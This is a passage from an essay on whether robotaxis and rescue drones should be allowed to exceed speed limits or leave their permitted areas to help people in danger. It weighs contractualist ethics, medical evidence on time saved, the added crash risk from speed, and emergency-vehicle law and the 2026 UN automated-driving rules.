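That seems a good reason to set a policy in advance. If remote operators decided each case separately while watching the passenger on a screen, a company could end up with a practice that none of its passengers would have accepted beforehand.

Rüger thinks ex ante reasoning has serious faults of its own. He imagines that doctors test all million children and find that a vaccine will fail for 1,000 of them, but a computer failure then erases the names. The children's prospects are the same as before, yet on Frick's view the vaccine becomes permissible because the doctors no longer know which children it will fail. According to Zameska, some contractualists want an ex post version of the theory that treats cases alike when the statistical loss is equal, which would presumably make the lost names irrelevant.

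In another of Rüger's cases, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. An onlooker must choose whether the villain shoots at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose heavy glass will deflect the bullets but disfigure the hostages, leaving each at 9.5 on a scale where full health is 10. If the onlooker can see that a woman named Zeta is in the weak box, any contractualist will spare her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage expects to lose about 0.38 points if the villain shoots at the weak box and about 0.48 if he shoots at the other 25, so shooting at the weak box is in everybody's ex ante interest. Rüger cannot see why opaque glass should matter, and he thinks ex ante contractualism adds up small harms after all.

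The glass boxes example is relevant to how broad a rescue exception should be. If robotaxis also sped for passengers with broken wrists or migraines, the policy might be in everyone's ex ante interest even though it occasionally killed a pedestrian to spare thousands of passengers some pain. Anyone who shares Rüger's discomfort will want to limit the exception to threats to life. The policy would then risk some deaths only to prevent others, and the ex ante and ex post approaches would mostly agree, provided that everyone runs the same risks.

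### People who carry the risk and get nothing for it

In a real city, the benefits and risks aren't shared equally. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a fleet with nine false alarms per real emergency, only 800,000 residents ever ride in robotaxis, and half the danger falls on 20,000 people who live beside the hospital and never use them. Each rider's yearly risk of dying falls by nearly six in a million, while the risk to each hospital neighbour rises by 25 in a million. The exception is wrong on the ex ante approach, because the neighbours have the strongest individual complaint, but it may be right on the ex post approach, because it still saves five people for each one it kills. In practice, the company could probably avoid the dispute by not speeding on those streets.

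Verweij finds the same problem in livestock farming, which sometimes causes outbreaks of diseases such as swine flu. Meat-eaters can hardly complain about a small risk that comes with something they enjoy, but a vegan who catches the disease can. Likewise, a robotaxi company can tell its passengers that the exception is in their own interest, but it can't say that to a cyclist who never wanted a robotaxi.

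Speeding also risks making the car the cause of a death. A passenger who dies of a heart attack at the posted speed wasn't killed by the car, but a cyclist fatally hit at twice that speed was, and a company had decided that the car could go that fast. Many people think killing is worse than letting die. One of the two main objections to standard consequentialism given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* is that it can require killing one innocent person to save two others.

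On the other hand, the company doesn't intend to hit the cyclist, and ordinary driving also puts him at some risk. Most societies let ambulances speed, which they couldn't justify if it were always wrong to endanger bystanders for a patient's sake. It seems more reasonable to give more weight to harm the car causes than to harm it allows. If a death the car causes counts five times as much as one it fails to prevent, the break-even point in the example falls from 49 false alarms per real emergency to nine. Philosophers haven't agreed on a figure. Someone who rides and walks equally often might not want any extra weight, since she has little reason to care whether a car or a heart attack kills her, but the hospital's neighbours have much more reason to insist on it.

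*Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021), a report from the International Telecommunication Union, reproduces recommendations from a European Commission expert group on the ethics of automated vehicles. They support arguments both for and against breaking a limit in an emergency. The group regards traffic rules as a means to safety, not an end, and wants regulators to consider when a vehicle should be free to break one or should hand the decision to a human. It also recommends that vehicles take more care around pedestrians and cyclists, to make up for how exposed they are. Letting a car speed to help someone inside it would shift danger from that person onto pedestrians and cyclists.

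A bystander injured by a rescue trip seems to deserve compensation, even if the policy was right. Endörfer, in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, argues that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why. On that view, the victim could not reasonably have rejected the operator's policy before the trip. An operator that wants a rescue exception should probably expect to pay for the harm that rescues cause.

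### Whether a machine can owe anyone help

A robotaxi has no conscience and blaming it achieves nothing, so it makes more sense to ask what its makers and operators owe. They choose how it behaves and have time to think about it. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, Goodall (2014) observes that a human driver decides how to crash on the spot, while an automated car's programmer decides months or years earlier. In *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, Goodall (2014) treats an automated vehicle as a moral agent at one point "for simplicity", but notes that laws about a duty to act apply to persons rather than products.

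The duties of the robotaxi company and the drone's owner depend partly on their relationship with the person in danger. The company took the woman on as a passenger, and she can't get out of a moving car, so it owes her more than the drone's owner owes a stranger in the lake. (American common law makes a similar distinction and generally doesn't require anyone to rescue a stranger.) But this greater duty doesn't entitle the company to endanger other people to help her.

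In Goodall's main example, a car could help a pedestrian at some risk to its own passenger. The car has stopped in traffic near a crossing when a distracted driver comes up behind at 30 mph. It could pull into the next lane, but then the other driver might hit someone on the crossing. If it stays, it absorbs the impact and its passenger may get whiplash. A strictly utilitarian car would stay even if the crash left its passenger quadriplegic, since that is better than a death, and Goodall expects most people to find this unacceptable. A duty-based approach might require the sacrifice only when the harm to the passenger is "comparable" to the danger to the pedestrian. That can't be right as it stands, and he thinks the acceptable risk to the passenger is probably somewhat lower. Nobody has worked out how much lower, though programming the car requires a fairly precise answer.

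If the car is empty, staying put risks only damage to the car, and it is hard to see a good objection to that. Singer and Scanlon limit the duty to rescue because rescuers have lives and plans of their own, and an empty car or drone has neither. So a company should probably be more willing to risk an empty machine than a person would be to risk injury, as long as only the machine is at risk.

Goodall also worries that carmakers will hide excessive protection of a car's own occupants inside complicated software, because owners want cars that put them first. A robotaxi that speeds to help its own passengers would appeal to customers for the same reason. Someone other than the maker should check how much a rule allowing this would endanger other people.

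Surveys give little sign that the public expects heroics. ITU reports one on the "Molly problem", in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl named Molly as she crosses the road alone, with no witnesses. The researchers asked about three actions after a collision, taken from the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic: stopping at the scene, calling the police and recording what happened. The great majority of respondents expected automated vehicles to do all three, and respondents clearly thought the vehicles should. They judged a crash morally worse when the car couldn't do these things, even if that made no difference to the victim. They were also willing to pay for the equipment needed, though less willing than their stated preference for cars with it would suggest.

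The result gives some support to the idea that people value a machine's response to someone in trouble regardless of its consequences. But a car that has just hit a child has a much closer connection to her than a drone has to a swimmer it happens to film. And a car can do all three things without exceeding any limit, so the survey is no evidence that people would want a car to speed.

### Asimov's inaction clause

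Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Goodall rewrites the law for automated vehicles and shows that it would work badly if taken literally. The car couldn't brake hard to avoid a collision, because that might give its passengers whiplash, and it might not leave the driveway at all, because traffic is dangerous.

Asimov explored the inaction clause in his 1947 story "Little Lost Robot". Researchers at a space base sometimes have to work in gamma radiation that is harmless to people for short periods. The robots can't ignore the danger, so they rush in to drag the researchers out. This stops the work, and stronger radiation destroys the robots' brains before they reach anyone. Ordering them to keep back doesn't help, because the First Law outranks the law that makes them obey. So the manufacturer secretly supplies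 some robots without the inaction clause, whose First Law only forbids them to harm people. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin is horrified. She points out that such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to.

The researchers in the story had knowingly accepted the risk, but the robots couldn't defer to their judgment. A real machine with a strict duty to rescue would often meet people like them, such as a swimmer practising holding her breath or a passenger who knows that her chest pain is a panic attack. A rescue exception permits but doesn't require the machine to exceed a limit when the danger is serious enough, so it can hold back when the swimmer waves it away. It would still have to call for help and stay nearby while keeping to its ordinary limits, so its makers wouldn't face the choice in Asimov's story between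 robots that interfere with everyone and robots that can let someone die.

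## Would driving faster save the patient?

A rescue exception for robotaxis is worth having only if driving faster saves some passengers. In the invented city, a fast drive saved one in 200 of the passengers who were truly in danger. A realistic figure depends on how much a patient's chances fall with each minute of delay and how many minutes a faster drive gains.

### How survival falls with delay

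Minutes matter most in cardiac arrest, when the heart stops pumping blood. In a heart attack, by contrast, a blocked artery starves part of the heart, and the patient is usually awake, though the attack can lead to an arrest. *Relationship Between Emergency Medical Services Response Time and Bystander Intervention* (Goto, Funada and Goto, 2018) analysed 553,426 adults in Japan who had an arrest outside hospital. After adjustment for age, heart rhythm and other factors, each extra minute before the ambulance arrived was associated with 11% lower odds of surviving a month with at most moderate brain damage. Only 1.6% of patients who got no help from a bystander survived in that condition, so for them each extra minute corresponded to a drop of roughly 0.2 percentage points.

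Estimates from other cities are of the same order. In Taipei, the chance of leaving hospital alive fell by 7% for each minute that advanced care was delayed, according to *Influence of advanced life support response time on out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, which covers 4,278 arrests. Sund (2013), in *Developing an analytical tool for evaluating EMS system design changes*, combined simulated driving times around Stockholm with survival records and estimated that survival would rise from 3.9% to 4.6% if ambulances arrived a minute sooner. But all these studies measured how long help took to reach the patient. The value of a minute may be quite different when a speeding robotaxi is taking the patient to help.

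Stroke is a better match, because most of the treatment happens in hospital. *Prehospital Use of Lights and Sirens in Stroke* (Wham, Nicke and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,161 stroke patients in two US states, three quarters of whom travelled with lights and sirens. Those patients typically rode for 8.9 minutes, against 11.6 for the others, and got a brain scan about ten minutes sooner after arrival. But they did not get clot-dissolving drugs or clot removal any sooner after arrival, and were no better off when they left hospital.

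That result is weaker evidence against speed than it looks. Wham and colleagues measured treatment times from the hospital door, so their figures leave out any minutes saved on the road. They also cite an estimate that each minute saved before clot removal gives a patient another week of independent life. Only about 6% of their patients had that procedure, and saving 2.7 minutes could have a benefit too small for a study of this size to detect. However, advance warning to the hospital was associated with a 31% shorter wait for the scan, and a robotaxi company can phone ahead without the car speeding.

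For major bleeding, the evidence conflicts. Limbäck, Lapidus and Bäckström (2026), in *Prehospital times and outcomes for hypotensive trauma patients in Sweden*, note that some earlier studies found no link between time before hospital and survival. *A scoping review of worldwide studies evaluating the effects of prehospital time* also found mixed results. One study it reviewed, from Western Australia, found that rural patients, who took a median of 11.6 hours to reach full treatment, had twice the risk of death of city patients, who took 59 minutes. Another, from urban Scandinavia, found that total time before hospital, typically 35 minutes, made no difference to deaths. Delays of hours probably matter, but it is hard to say the same of one or two minutes.

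Ambulance crews do more for the patients who are closest to death, which is part of why the effect of delay is hard to measure. In *Influence of on-scene time and prehospital interventions on inhospital mortality*, which covers 13,533 trauma patients, those who died had spent 11.4 minutes with the crew at the scene, and the survivors had spent 9.6. But 32% of those who died had needed advanced resuscitation, compared with 0.1% of the survivors, so the longer stop may have reflected worse injuries rather than caused the deaths.

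The woman in the robotaxi has chest pain, so she may be having a heart attack. Doctors treat the most urgent kind by reopening the blocked artery. *The effects of prehospital system delays on the treatment efficacy* gives typical delays of 71 minutes between the first symptoms and the emergency call, 59 minutes between the call and the hospital, and 35 minutes between arrival and the opening of the artery. Saving two minutes on the road would cut the total by about 1%. She could easily save more time by reporting the pain as soon as it starts. *Door-to-Balloon Time and Mortality in STEMI With Cardiogenic Shock* (Saito, Inohara and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier studies of treatment delay and death gave mixed results even for heart attack patients in shock, whose circulation is failing.

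Most people who travel by ambulance don't have a condition in which minutes matter. *Lights and Siren Transport and the Need for Hospital Intervention* (Bertholet, Pasquier and colleagues, 2020) covered 324 patients without injuries who arrived at a Swiss hospital by ambulance. Within 15 minutes of arrival, 14% had an urgent procedure that the crew could not have done properly themselves. That rose to 60% among the 67 patients driven with lights and sirens, so trained crews who had examined the patient still hurried unnecessarily in four cases out of ten. The share can be far lower for particular complaints. *Safety of Tiered-Dispatch for 911 Calls for Abdominal Pain* found a time-critical event in only 0.021% of calls for abdominal pain.

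### How many minutes a faster drive saves

*Emergency versus standard response* (Rehn, Davies and colleagues, 2017) measured how much time lights, sirens and exemptions from traffic rules save when London's Air Ambulance sends doctors out by car. An identical second car made the same trip as the medical team while obeying every signal and limit. The emergency car arrived 14 minutes sooner (95% confidence interval 9 to 19), which cut the journey time by 55%. The comparison covered 40 responses in 2016, according to Medical Xpress' *Applying traffic rule exemptions helps emergency vehicles reach patients faster* (2017).

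American studies mostly found much smaller savings. A 2017 NHTSA report reviewed 15 studies, and EMS1 gives the average savings as 2.5 minutes on the way to the patient and 2.4 on the way to hospital. Lights and sirens saved 43.5 seconds per transport in Greenville, North Carolina, 1 minute 46 seconds per response in Syracuse and about three minutes in Minneapolis, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *EMS Myth 4*. Even in Washington, D.C., responses were only 3.6 minutes faster with lights and sirens, ACEP Now reports.

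The speeds in the London study explain much of this gap. The law-abiding car averaged 20.1 km/h, so it must have spent much of the trip in queues or at red lights. The emergency car averaged 46.1 km/h, which an ordinary driver could lawfully reach on many empty city streets. Most of the emergency car's advantage therefore came from not having to stop. The trips were also long, about nine kilometres, and the emergency car had a trained navigator while the other relied on satellite navigation. According to Medical Xpress, the researchers studied a single urban service and warned that road layout and traffic would change the result elsewhere.

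Some American estimates of the time sirens save may be too low. Trips with sirens tend to differ from trips without them, so simply comparing journey times can hide the benefit. In the Swiss study, the median journey took 14 minutes with or without sirens, but the siren trips covered 13 kilometres and the others four.

A robotaxi has no siren, so other drivers won't pull over for it. If its rescue exception covers only speed, it will still wait in queues and at red lights. In London's daytime traffic, permission to exceed the speed limit would have saved it very little time. It would save more at night on nearly empty roads, where the speed limit slows the car.

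### What the extra speed costs

*Is Use of Warning Lights and Sirens Associated With Increased Risk* (Watanabe, Patterson and colleagues, 2018) counts crashes in records of about 19 million US ambulance responses from 2016. On the way to the scene, crews reported 5.4 crashes per 100,000 responses with lights and sirens and 4.6 without. With a patient on board, the difference was much larger, at 17.1 crashes per 100,000 transports with lights and sirens and 7.0 without, or about one extra crash per 10,000 transports. The true numbers are probably higher, because the records only include crashes that delayed the ambulance. They also leave out the "wake effect", in which other vehicles crash as traffic starts moving again behind an ambulance. Wham and colleagues cite an estimate that wake-effect crashes are about five times as common as crashes that directly involve an ambulance.

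These rates don't transfer well to a robotaxi. Prohn and Herbig (2023), in *Potentially Critical Driving Situations During “Blue-light” Driving*, watched 1,125 minutes of video from German ambulances on emergency runs and counted 2,048 potentially critical situations, almost two a minute, which they grouped into right of way, pedestrian crossings, overtaking and other. A robotaxi that drove faster but still gave way and stopped at crossings would avoid many of these. It would also disrupt other traffic less, since nobody would pull over for it. But a pedestrian who steps out in front of it would have no warning and may expect a car doing 50.

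The relationship between speed and deaths is more useful here, because much of it is physics. A faster car needs more distance to stop and hits with more energy, as ETSC's *The mathematical relation between collision risk and speed* (2019) explains. The Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson turned this into the power model, which predicts fatal crashes from the ratio of the new speed to the old one:

fatal crashes after ÷ fatal crashes before = (new speed ÷ old speed)⁴

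Nilsson proposed smaller exponents for less serious crashes, down to 2 for all crashes that injure someone. For fatal crashes, *A re-parameterisation of the Power Model* (Elvik, 2013) gives 4.1 on rural roads and motorways but only 2.6 on urban and residential roads, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 4.9. An exponential curve, in which the same increase in km/h always multiplies the risk by the same factor, fits the data about as well. *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety* (Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues, 2019) uses only studies published after 2000 and gives 5.5 for the number of people killed, but from only 18 estimates. An exponent of 4 is a reasonable middle value, but the true value for a city street could be much higher or lower.

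Most of these estimates are for all the traffic on a road speeding up, whereas a rescue exception would speed up one car. Elvik and colleagues reanalysed three Australian studies of individual drivers and found a relationship of the same shape, perhaps slightly weaker.

All the drivers in this research were human. An automated car may react faster, which should lower its risk at any speed, but its risk could still rise more steeply with speed. Elvik and colleagues make this argument about modern safety systems: a car that can just avoid a collision at 50 km/h may fail to at 55, while an older car would have crashed at both speeds. The model also depends on the driver being about as competent at the higher speed. If the developer has never tested the car's sensors and software at 65 km/h on a street with a limit of 50, nobody knows whether the car is about as competent at that speed.

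### A six-kilometre trip

Suppose the hospital is six kilometres away and the robotaxi drives at a steady 65 km/h instead of 50. The trip takes about 5.5 minutes instead of 7.2, saving the passenger about 1.7 minutes. That is close to the most she could save, because any red light or queue takes up part of the trip at either speed. The speed ratio is 1.3, and 1.3⁴ is about 2.9, so the risk of a fatal crash per kilometre nearly triples. With Elvik's urban exponent it would double, and with an exponent of 5.5 it would rise by a factor of 4.2.

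Driving even faster would be a worse trade-off. Another 15 km/h, to 80, would save only one more minute but add twice as much risk as the first 15 km/h did.

Whether 1.7 minutes is worth a tripled risk depends on how large the risk was to begin with. Speeding is worth it only if

*p* × *s* × *t* > *r*

where *p* is the chance that the case is time-critical, *s* the survival lost per minute, *t* the minutes saved and *r* the added expected deaths among all road users, including the passenger. This is the earlier test for false alarms in a different form. With *k* false alarms per real emergency, *p* is 1/(1 + *k*), and *s* × *t* is the chance that speed saves a passenger whose emergency is real.

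If we assume that ordinary driving kills one person per 100 million kilometres, a round number somewhat above the US average, then driving six kilometres at nearly three times the risk adds about 0.11 deaths per million trips, which is one estimate of *r*. If we instead use the ambulance data and assume that one in 100 of the extra crashes with sirens killed someone, *r* is higher, at about one death per million trips. Both estimates are far below the 1 in 10,000 chance that a fast trip would kill someone in the invented city, so that example probably greatly overstates the danger of a moderate increase in speed.

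Sund's model gives 0.7 percentage points per minute for *s*, which is surely too high because the model describes ambulances reaching people in cardiac arrest. The last column below uses a hundredth of that, an arbitrary value for conditions where nobody has measured a benefit from saving a minute or two. The values of *p* come from the Swiss study and the study of abdominal pain.

| Who gets a fast trip | *p* | Lives saved per million trips, *s* = 0.7 points | Lives saved per million trips, *s* = 0.007 points |
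|---|---|---|---|
| Patients whom Swiss crews drove with sirens | 60% | 7,100 | 71 |
| All ambulance patients in the Swiss study | 14% | 1,700 | 17 |
| Callers with abdominal pain | 0.021% | 2.5 | 0.025 |

Speeding passes the test easily in the first two rows, even with the low value of *s* and the higher estimate of *r*. For abdominal pain, it fails at the low value of *s* with either estimate of *r*. At that value of *s*, speeding breaks even when *p* is roughly 1 in 1,000 with the lower *r*, or about 1 in 120 with the higher *r*. If a company let its cars speed for every passenger who felt unwell, *p* might well fall below the break-even point. How accurately a machine could estimate *p* is a separate problem.

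The calculation therefore supports speeding more than the ambulance studies might suggest, at least for a moderate increase on a clear road. But there are good reasons not to rely on it too heavily. It leaves out crashes that injure people without killing them, which are far more common than fatal ones. It also assumes the crash risk of average human driving, and a car going faster than its developer tested could be much more dangerous. And if hospital staff need half an hour to prepare the treatment anyway, *s* could be practically zero, and then no value of *p* would justify the risk.

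*t* also depends on the best lawful option, and it is negative if an ambulance could meet the car before the car could reach the hospital by speeding. Whether the law would allow the robotaxi to speed is a separate question.

### When driving is the wrong aid

If the passenger's heart stops on the way, the test misleadingly makes speeding seem most justified, because cardiac arrest has the highest *s*. She needs chest compressions within minutes to keep some blood flowing to her brain, and often a shock from a defibrillator to restore a working rhythm. Both can be given outside a hospital. But a robotaxi carrying one passenger has nobody on board to do compressions, so she gets no treatment while it drives.

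In the Japanese data, 15.8% of patients whom a bystander had shocked with a defibrillator survived with at most moderate brain damage, compared with 1.6% of those who got no help from bystanders. The gap is partly because the patients who got a shock were somewhat younger and far more of them had a heart rhythm that a shock can correct. After adjustment for these factors, their odds were still 4.7 times as high. Goto and colleagues' figure for delay implies that an ambulance would have to arrive about 13 minutes sooner to make the same difference. Patients who got chest compressions without rescue breaths had odds 1.3 times as high, equivalent to an ambulance arriving about 2.4 minutes sooner, which is more than the 1.7 minutes the robotaxi gains by speeding.

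Patients survive most often when the crew is already there. *Do differences in emergency medical services (EMS) response time to an arrest* reports 30-day survival of 27.3% when the crew saw the arrest, 17.5% when a bystander saw it and the patient got bystander compressions, and 5.0% when a bystander saw it and nobody gave compressions. These groups differ in other ways too, but the order is consistent with early treatment improving survival.

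A robotaxi carrying a passenger in cardiac arrest should usually stop wherever someone can start treatment soonest. That might be beside people on the pavement, whom a dispatcher can talk through compressions over the car's speaker, or at a nearby fire station that has a defibrillator. It could be the hospital entrance if the car is less than a minute away. If the car keeps driving, the ambulance crew also has to catch up with it. The choice is harder on an empty street at night, because if the car stops, the passenger waits alone for the ambulance. The car would then have to compare the ambulance's expected arrival time with its own travel time to the nearest person who can help.

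## What does road law allow in an emergency?

In the six-kilometre example, the robotaxi saved its passenger about 1.7 minutes by driving at 65 km/h where the limit was 50. An ambulance with its siren on could lawfully drive at that speed on the same street, but in California the robotaxi has no such exemption, no matter how ill its passenger is.

### Why an ambulance may speed

California's exemption for emergency vehicles is in sections 21055 and 21056 of its Vehicle Code. A state appeal court summarised it in *Kim v. County of San Bernardino* (2014) by quoting a 1982 decision. According to that passage, as reproduced by the legal research service Alexi, the driver of an authorised emergency vehicle may break certain road rules, including speed and right-of-way laws, while carrying out a specified emergency function. The driver must turn on a red light, and a siren where necessary, to warn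 other road users. A court can't then find the driver negligent just for breaking one of those rules, but it can if the driver failed to show due regard for other people's safety.

So an ambulance that hits a cyclist at 65 km/h is not automatically at fault, and it is not automatically in the clear either.

A robotaxi with a sick passenger is arguably doing an ambulance's job, but nobody has authorised it as an emergency vehicle, and it has no red light or siren. The missing siren matters because the exemption lets an ambulance put other people at extra risk only if it warns them, so that they can get out of the way.

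A company could fit its cars with lights and sirens and ask the state to authorise them. That would put sirens on thousands of cars that hardly ever carry an emergency patient, and if false alarms were common, other drivers might start to ignore the sirens. It would also bring back the dangers of siren driving.

An automated ambulance has a much better case. It could have the authorisation, the lights and the siren, and it would carry real patients. But the court's summary refers to a driver who activates the warnings and exercises due regard "under the circumstances", so a court would have to decide who counts as the driver when software does the driving. If there were a crew on board, they could decide that the trip was an emergency and switch on the siren, leaving only the driving to the software. Even then, somebody would have to show that the software exercises due regard at a red light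 with the siren on, which is a different skill from ordinary driving.

Britain's rules for emergency vehicles are in section 87 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, and Germany's are in section 35 of the StVO, its road traffic regulations. Their conditions may differ from California's, so an automated ambulance that qualifies for an exemption in one country might not qualify in another.

### The private driver's excuse

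Suppose the woman's husband had been driving her to hospital, and the police stopped him for driving at 65 km/h. He would have no exemption, but he might have a necessity defence, which applies to someone who broke a rule to prevent a greater and imminent harm. How far it covers traffic offences depends on the jurisdiction.

He can easily argue from her crushing chest pain that the harm was serious and imminent, but it is hard to argue that speeding would have prevented it. Saving 1.7 minutes improves her chance of survival by about 1.2 percentage points using the figure for cardiac arrest, which is surely too high for her, and by about 1 in 8,000 using the low figure from the same example. If an ambulance could have met them sooner, speeding prevented nothing. A sympathetic court might not require these numbers and might ask only what a frightened man could reasonably have believed.

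That sympathy is harder to extend to a robotaxi company. When its engineers write a rescue exception, nobody is ill or in imminent danger. The husband had seconds to decide, but the company had months to ask a regulator for permission. If it didn't ask, or was refused, it would struggle to convince a judge that it had no choice.

False alarms make the problem worse. If the husband speeds because of what turns out to be a panic attack, he has made an honest mistake. In the invented city, the fleet makes 10,000 fast trips a year, and 9,000 of them are false alarms. The company knows in advance that there will be thousands of false alarms, though not which trips they will be. A court that applied a defence one trip at a time would have to excuse the 1,000 trips with a real emergency and then decide how to treat the other 9,000, although the same line of code produced them all.

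A court should probably judge the car's decision by what its sensors had detected when it made the decision. The company would have better evidence than the husband, since the car could log the estimated probability of an emergency, the predicted time saved and the ambulance's expected arrival. But the company would find out whether the defence worked only after a crash or a prosecution, and a regulator has to decide whether to allow the fleet on the road long before that. If society wants robotaxis to speed for dying passengers, it would be better to put the permission in writing beforehand than to hope judges will grant it later.

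Germany and France impose a legal duty to rescue, while common-law countries generally don't. But that duty doesn't by itself give permission to speed. Someone who calls an ambulance and stays with the patient has helped, and a robotaxi can do both within its operating limits.

### What the 2026 UN rules require

The UN vehicle standards forum voted in June 2026 for two parallel sets of rules on automated driving systems. One is UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. The other is a global technical regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as GTR No. 26, for a different group of countries, including the United States.

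Neither regulation directly binds a robotaxi in San Francisco. UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote, but a treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July still calls Regulation No. 185 a draft. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months, by the end of January 2027. The global technical regulation needs a further step in each country. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that governments are expected to start bringing some or all of it into their own law, and that any government that finds it can't must give notice of the reason.

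The draft on which NHTSA sought comments said the system "shall comply with traffic rules in accordance with the application of relevant law" where it operates, as quoted by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the US. The requirement seems to have survived. Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, a law firm's summary of the regulation, lists compliance with traffic rules among the things a system must do. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) reports that the last round of changes to Regulation No. 185 dealt mostly with numbering, fallback requirements and data recording.

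The quoted clause contains no exception for rescue, but it doesn't clearly forbid one, because it refers to "relevant law". If a country changed its traffic law to let automated vehicles exceed the speed limit by 15 km/h when a passenger is in mortal danger, a car that did so would presumably still comply with traffic rules. Without such a change, a manufacturer can't use the clause to justify speeding. It is less clear whether the clause also covers a defence like necessity, since someone who pleads necessity usually admits to breaking the rule.

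The draft also requires the system to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver" and to drive without causing collisions. Because compliance with traffic rules is a separate requirement, a manufacturer couldn't justify speeding just by showing that a competent and careful driver would speed up a little for a dying passenger, as many would. And if the car hit someone on the way, the manufacturer couldn't excuse the collision by arguing that such trips are worthwhile on average.

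The Alliance wants looser wording. It supports obeying traffic rules as a design objective, but objects that American traffic laws differ from place to place and often call for judgement, so a federal standard can't simply incorporate them. It would like the requirement built around the absence of unreasonable risk. That would leave much more room for a rescue exception, because a small added risk to save a life may well be reasonable. (The Alliance was thinking about how American carmakers certify their own vehicles, not about heart attacks.)

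### Guidance, police instructions and later amendments

A guidance document will accompany the two regulations, but it is unlikely to contain a rescue exception. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft guidance and interpretation document* (2026) describes the May draft as explaining the requirements without adding obligations, so the guidance probably can't remove obligations either. The forum was due to consider a later version in November 2026 and could adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

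The guidance could still matter in marginal cases, such as when a police officer is on the scene. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* summarises a proposed passage on how vehicles should respond to police and other "road safety agents". Its examples of instructions are to pull over, give way, stop after a collision, move out of the way, avoid a particular road and not overtake. These all make the car stop, yield or go somewhere else, and none makes it go faster.

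The same passage would let manufacturers meet the requirement by other means, such as remote intervention or allowing the officer to drive. An officer who found the woman in the robotaxi could then perhaps drive it, if it had a steering wheel. This would put a trained person in charge, but the robotaxi still wouldn't be an authorised emergency vehicle, and it would lack the red light required under the California court's summary of the law.

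Anyone who wants a rescue exception in the UN rules has a couple of years to propose one. A second phase of work is due to begin in The Hague on 7 December 2026, with draft amendments expected by January 2029. The work list summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) includes priority vehicles, road safety agents and remote assistance, but has no item on helping a sick passenger. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until 31 July 2027. The updated guidance may include chapters on emergency responders and on obeying the laws of several jurisdictions.

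### Permission has to come from national or state law

The European Union approves automated driving systems as products, but it too leaves traffic regulation to its member states. A carmaker with EU approval would still need each country's permission before its cars could speed to a hospital.

For driver assistance, where a person is still in charge, the rules published by the European Union distinguish between manoeuvres by who starts them. The system must be designed to follow national traffic rules in the manoeuvres it starts, and it only assists with those the driver starts. These rules did not apply to John Brandt's drive to hospital in Georgia, but his case shows why the distinction matters. Brandt was the driver and chose a faster profile, so legal responsibility for that choice could plausibly rest with him. The woman in the robotaxi is a passenger, so if her car speeds, no driver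 on board has made that choice.

California comes closest to allowing an autonomous vehicle to break traffic law in an emergency. Its certification rule excuses breaches that are "necessary to enhance the safety" of occupants or other road users. A manufacturer could argue that a faster trip would enhance the safety of a passenger who is having a heart attack.

The argument isn't hopeless, but it has at least three problems. It is hard to call speeding "necessary" when an ambulance could meet the car. "Safety" in a driving regulation most naturally means safety from crashes. And the clause gives no guidance on speeding that makes the occupant safer but everyone else less safe, as it would in a rescue. The clause also concerns only what a manufacturer must certify to the DMV, so a court might not excuse the speeding and might still blame the company for a crash. A company that wanted to rely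 on the clause would be wise to ask the DMV first.

### Liability when the speeding was deliberate

A maker that writes a rescue exception into an automated car's code can't say that it didn't intend the car to speed, as it could if the car had misread a sign. If the car kills a cyclist while driving at 65 km/h in a 50 zone under that exception, the cyclist's family can easily show from the code that the maker chose to allow that speed.

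According to the California court's summary, emergency drivers can't be found negligent solely because they broke a traffic rule, which suggests that other drivers lack that protection. A robotaxi company might therefore be in a worse legal position than an ambulance service after the same crash, even if its car had been driving more carefully.

The company's own safety analysis could help either side. A careful calculation that the exception would save five people for each one it killed is good evidence that the company acted reasonably, but it also shows that the company predicted the exception would kill someone and went ahead. Companies may be tempted to skip the calculation, which would be the worst outcome because nobody should switch on a rescue exception without one.

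It also has to be clear which company answers for the decision, as one firm may build the car, another write the software and a third run the service. The UK's Law Commissions proposed an "authorised self-driving entity" to deal with this. According to a UK government policy paper, this is whoever puts the vehicle forward for authorisation, whether the manufacturer, the software designer or a joint venture, and the authority would check its reputation and financial standing. The paper predates the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, so the Act and the rules made under it now take precedence. The idea is still attractive for a rescue exception, because one named company would have to defend the exception before any car used it and would need enough money to pay for the consequences.

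A legislature that wanted to allow rescue exceptions could copy part of California's approach to ambulances by lifting the speed limit under stated conditions and leaving the duty of care in place. It could go further and make the company compensate any bystander hurt on a rescue trip, even if the car drove carefully. The company could insure against the cost, and it would have a reason to limit false alarms because it would pay for the injuries they caused.

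Current incentives mostly favour keeping to the speed limit. If the passenger dies while the car obeys the law, her family would have to argue that the company should have broken it, which looks very hard to win. They would do better to argue that the company was slow to call an ambulance. If the car speeds and kills someone, the company has to defend a deliberate breach. A cautious legal department would therefore probably advise against a rescue exception, even if it would save lives overall.

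## May a machine leave its permitted area to help?

Even with permission to speed, the robotaxi couldn't take the woman with chest pain all the way to the nearest hospital, because the last few streets are outside the area where it may drive itself. The delivery drone has a similar problem because its permitted area ends at the waterline.

Researchers can roughly estimate how much more dangerous a car becomes at 65 km/h instead of 50, but nobody can make a similar estimate for leaving a permitted area. Outside the boundary, it may be just as safe as inside or far more dangerous, depending on the reason for the boundary.

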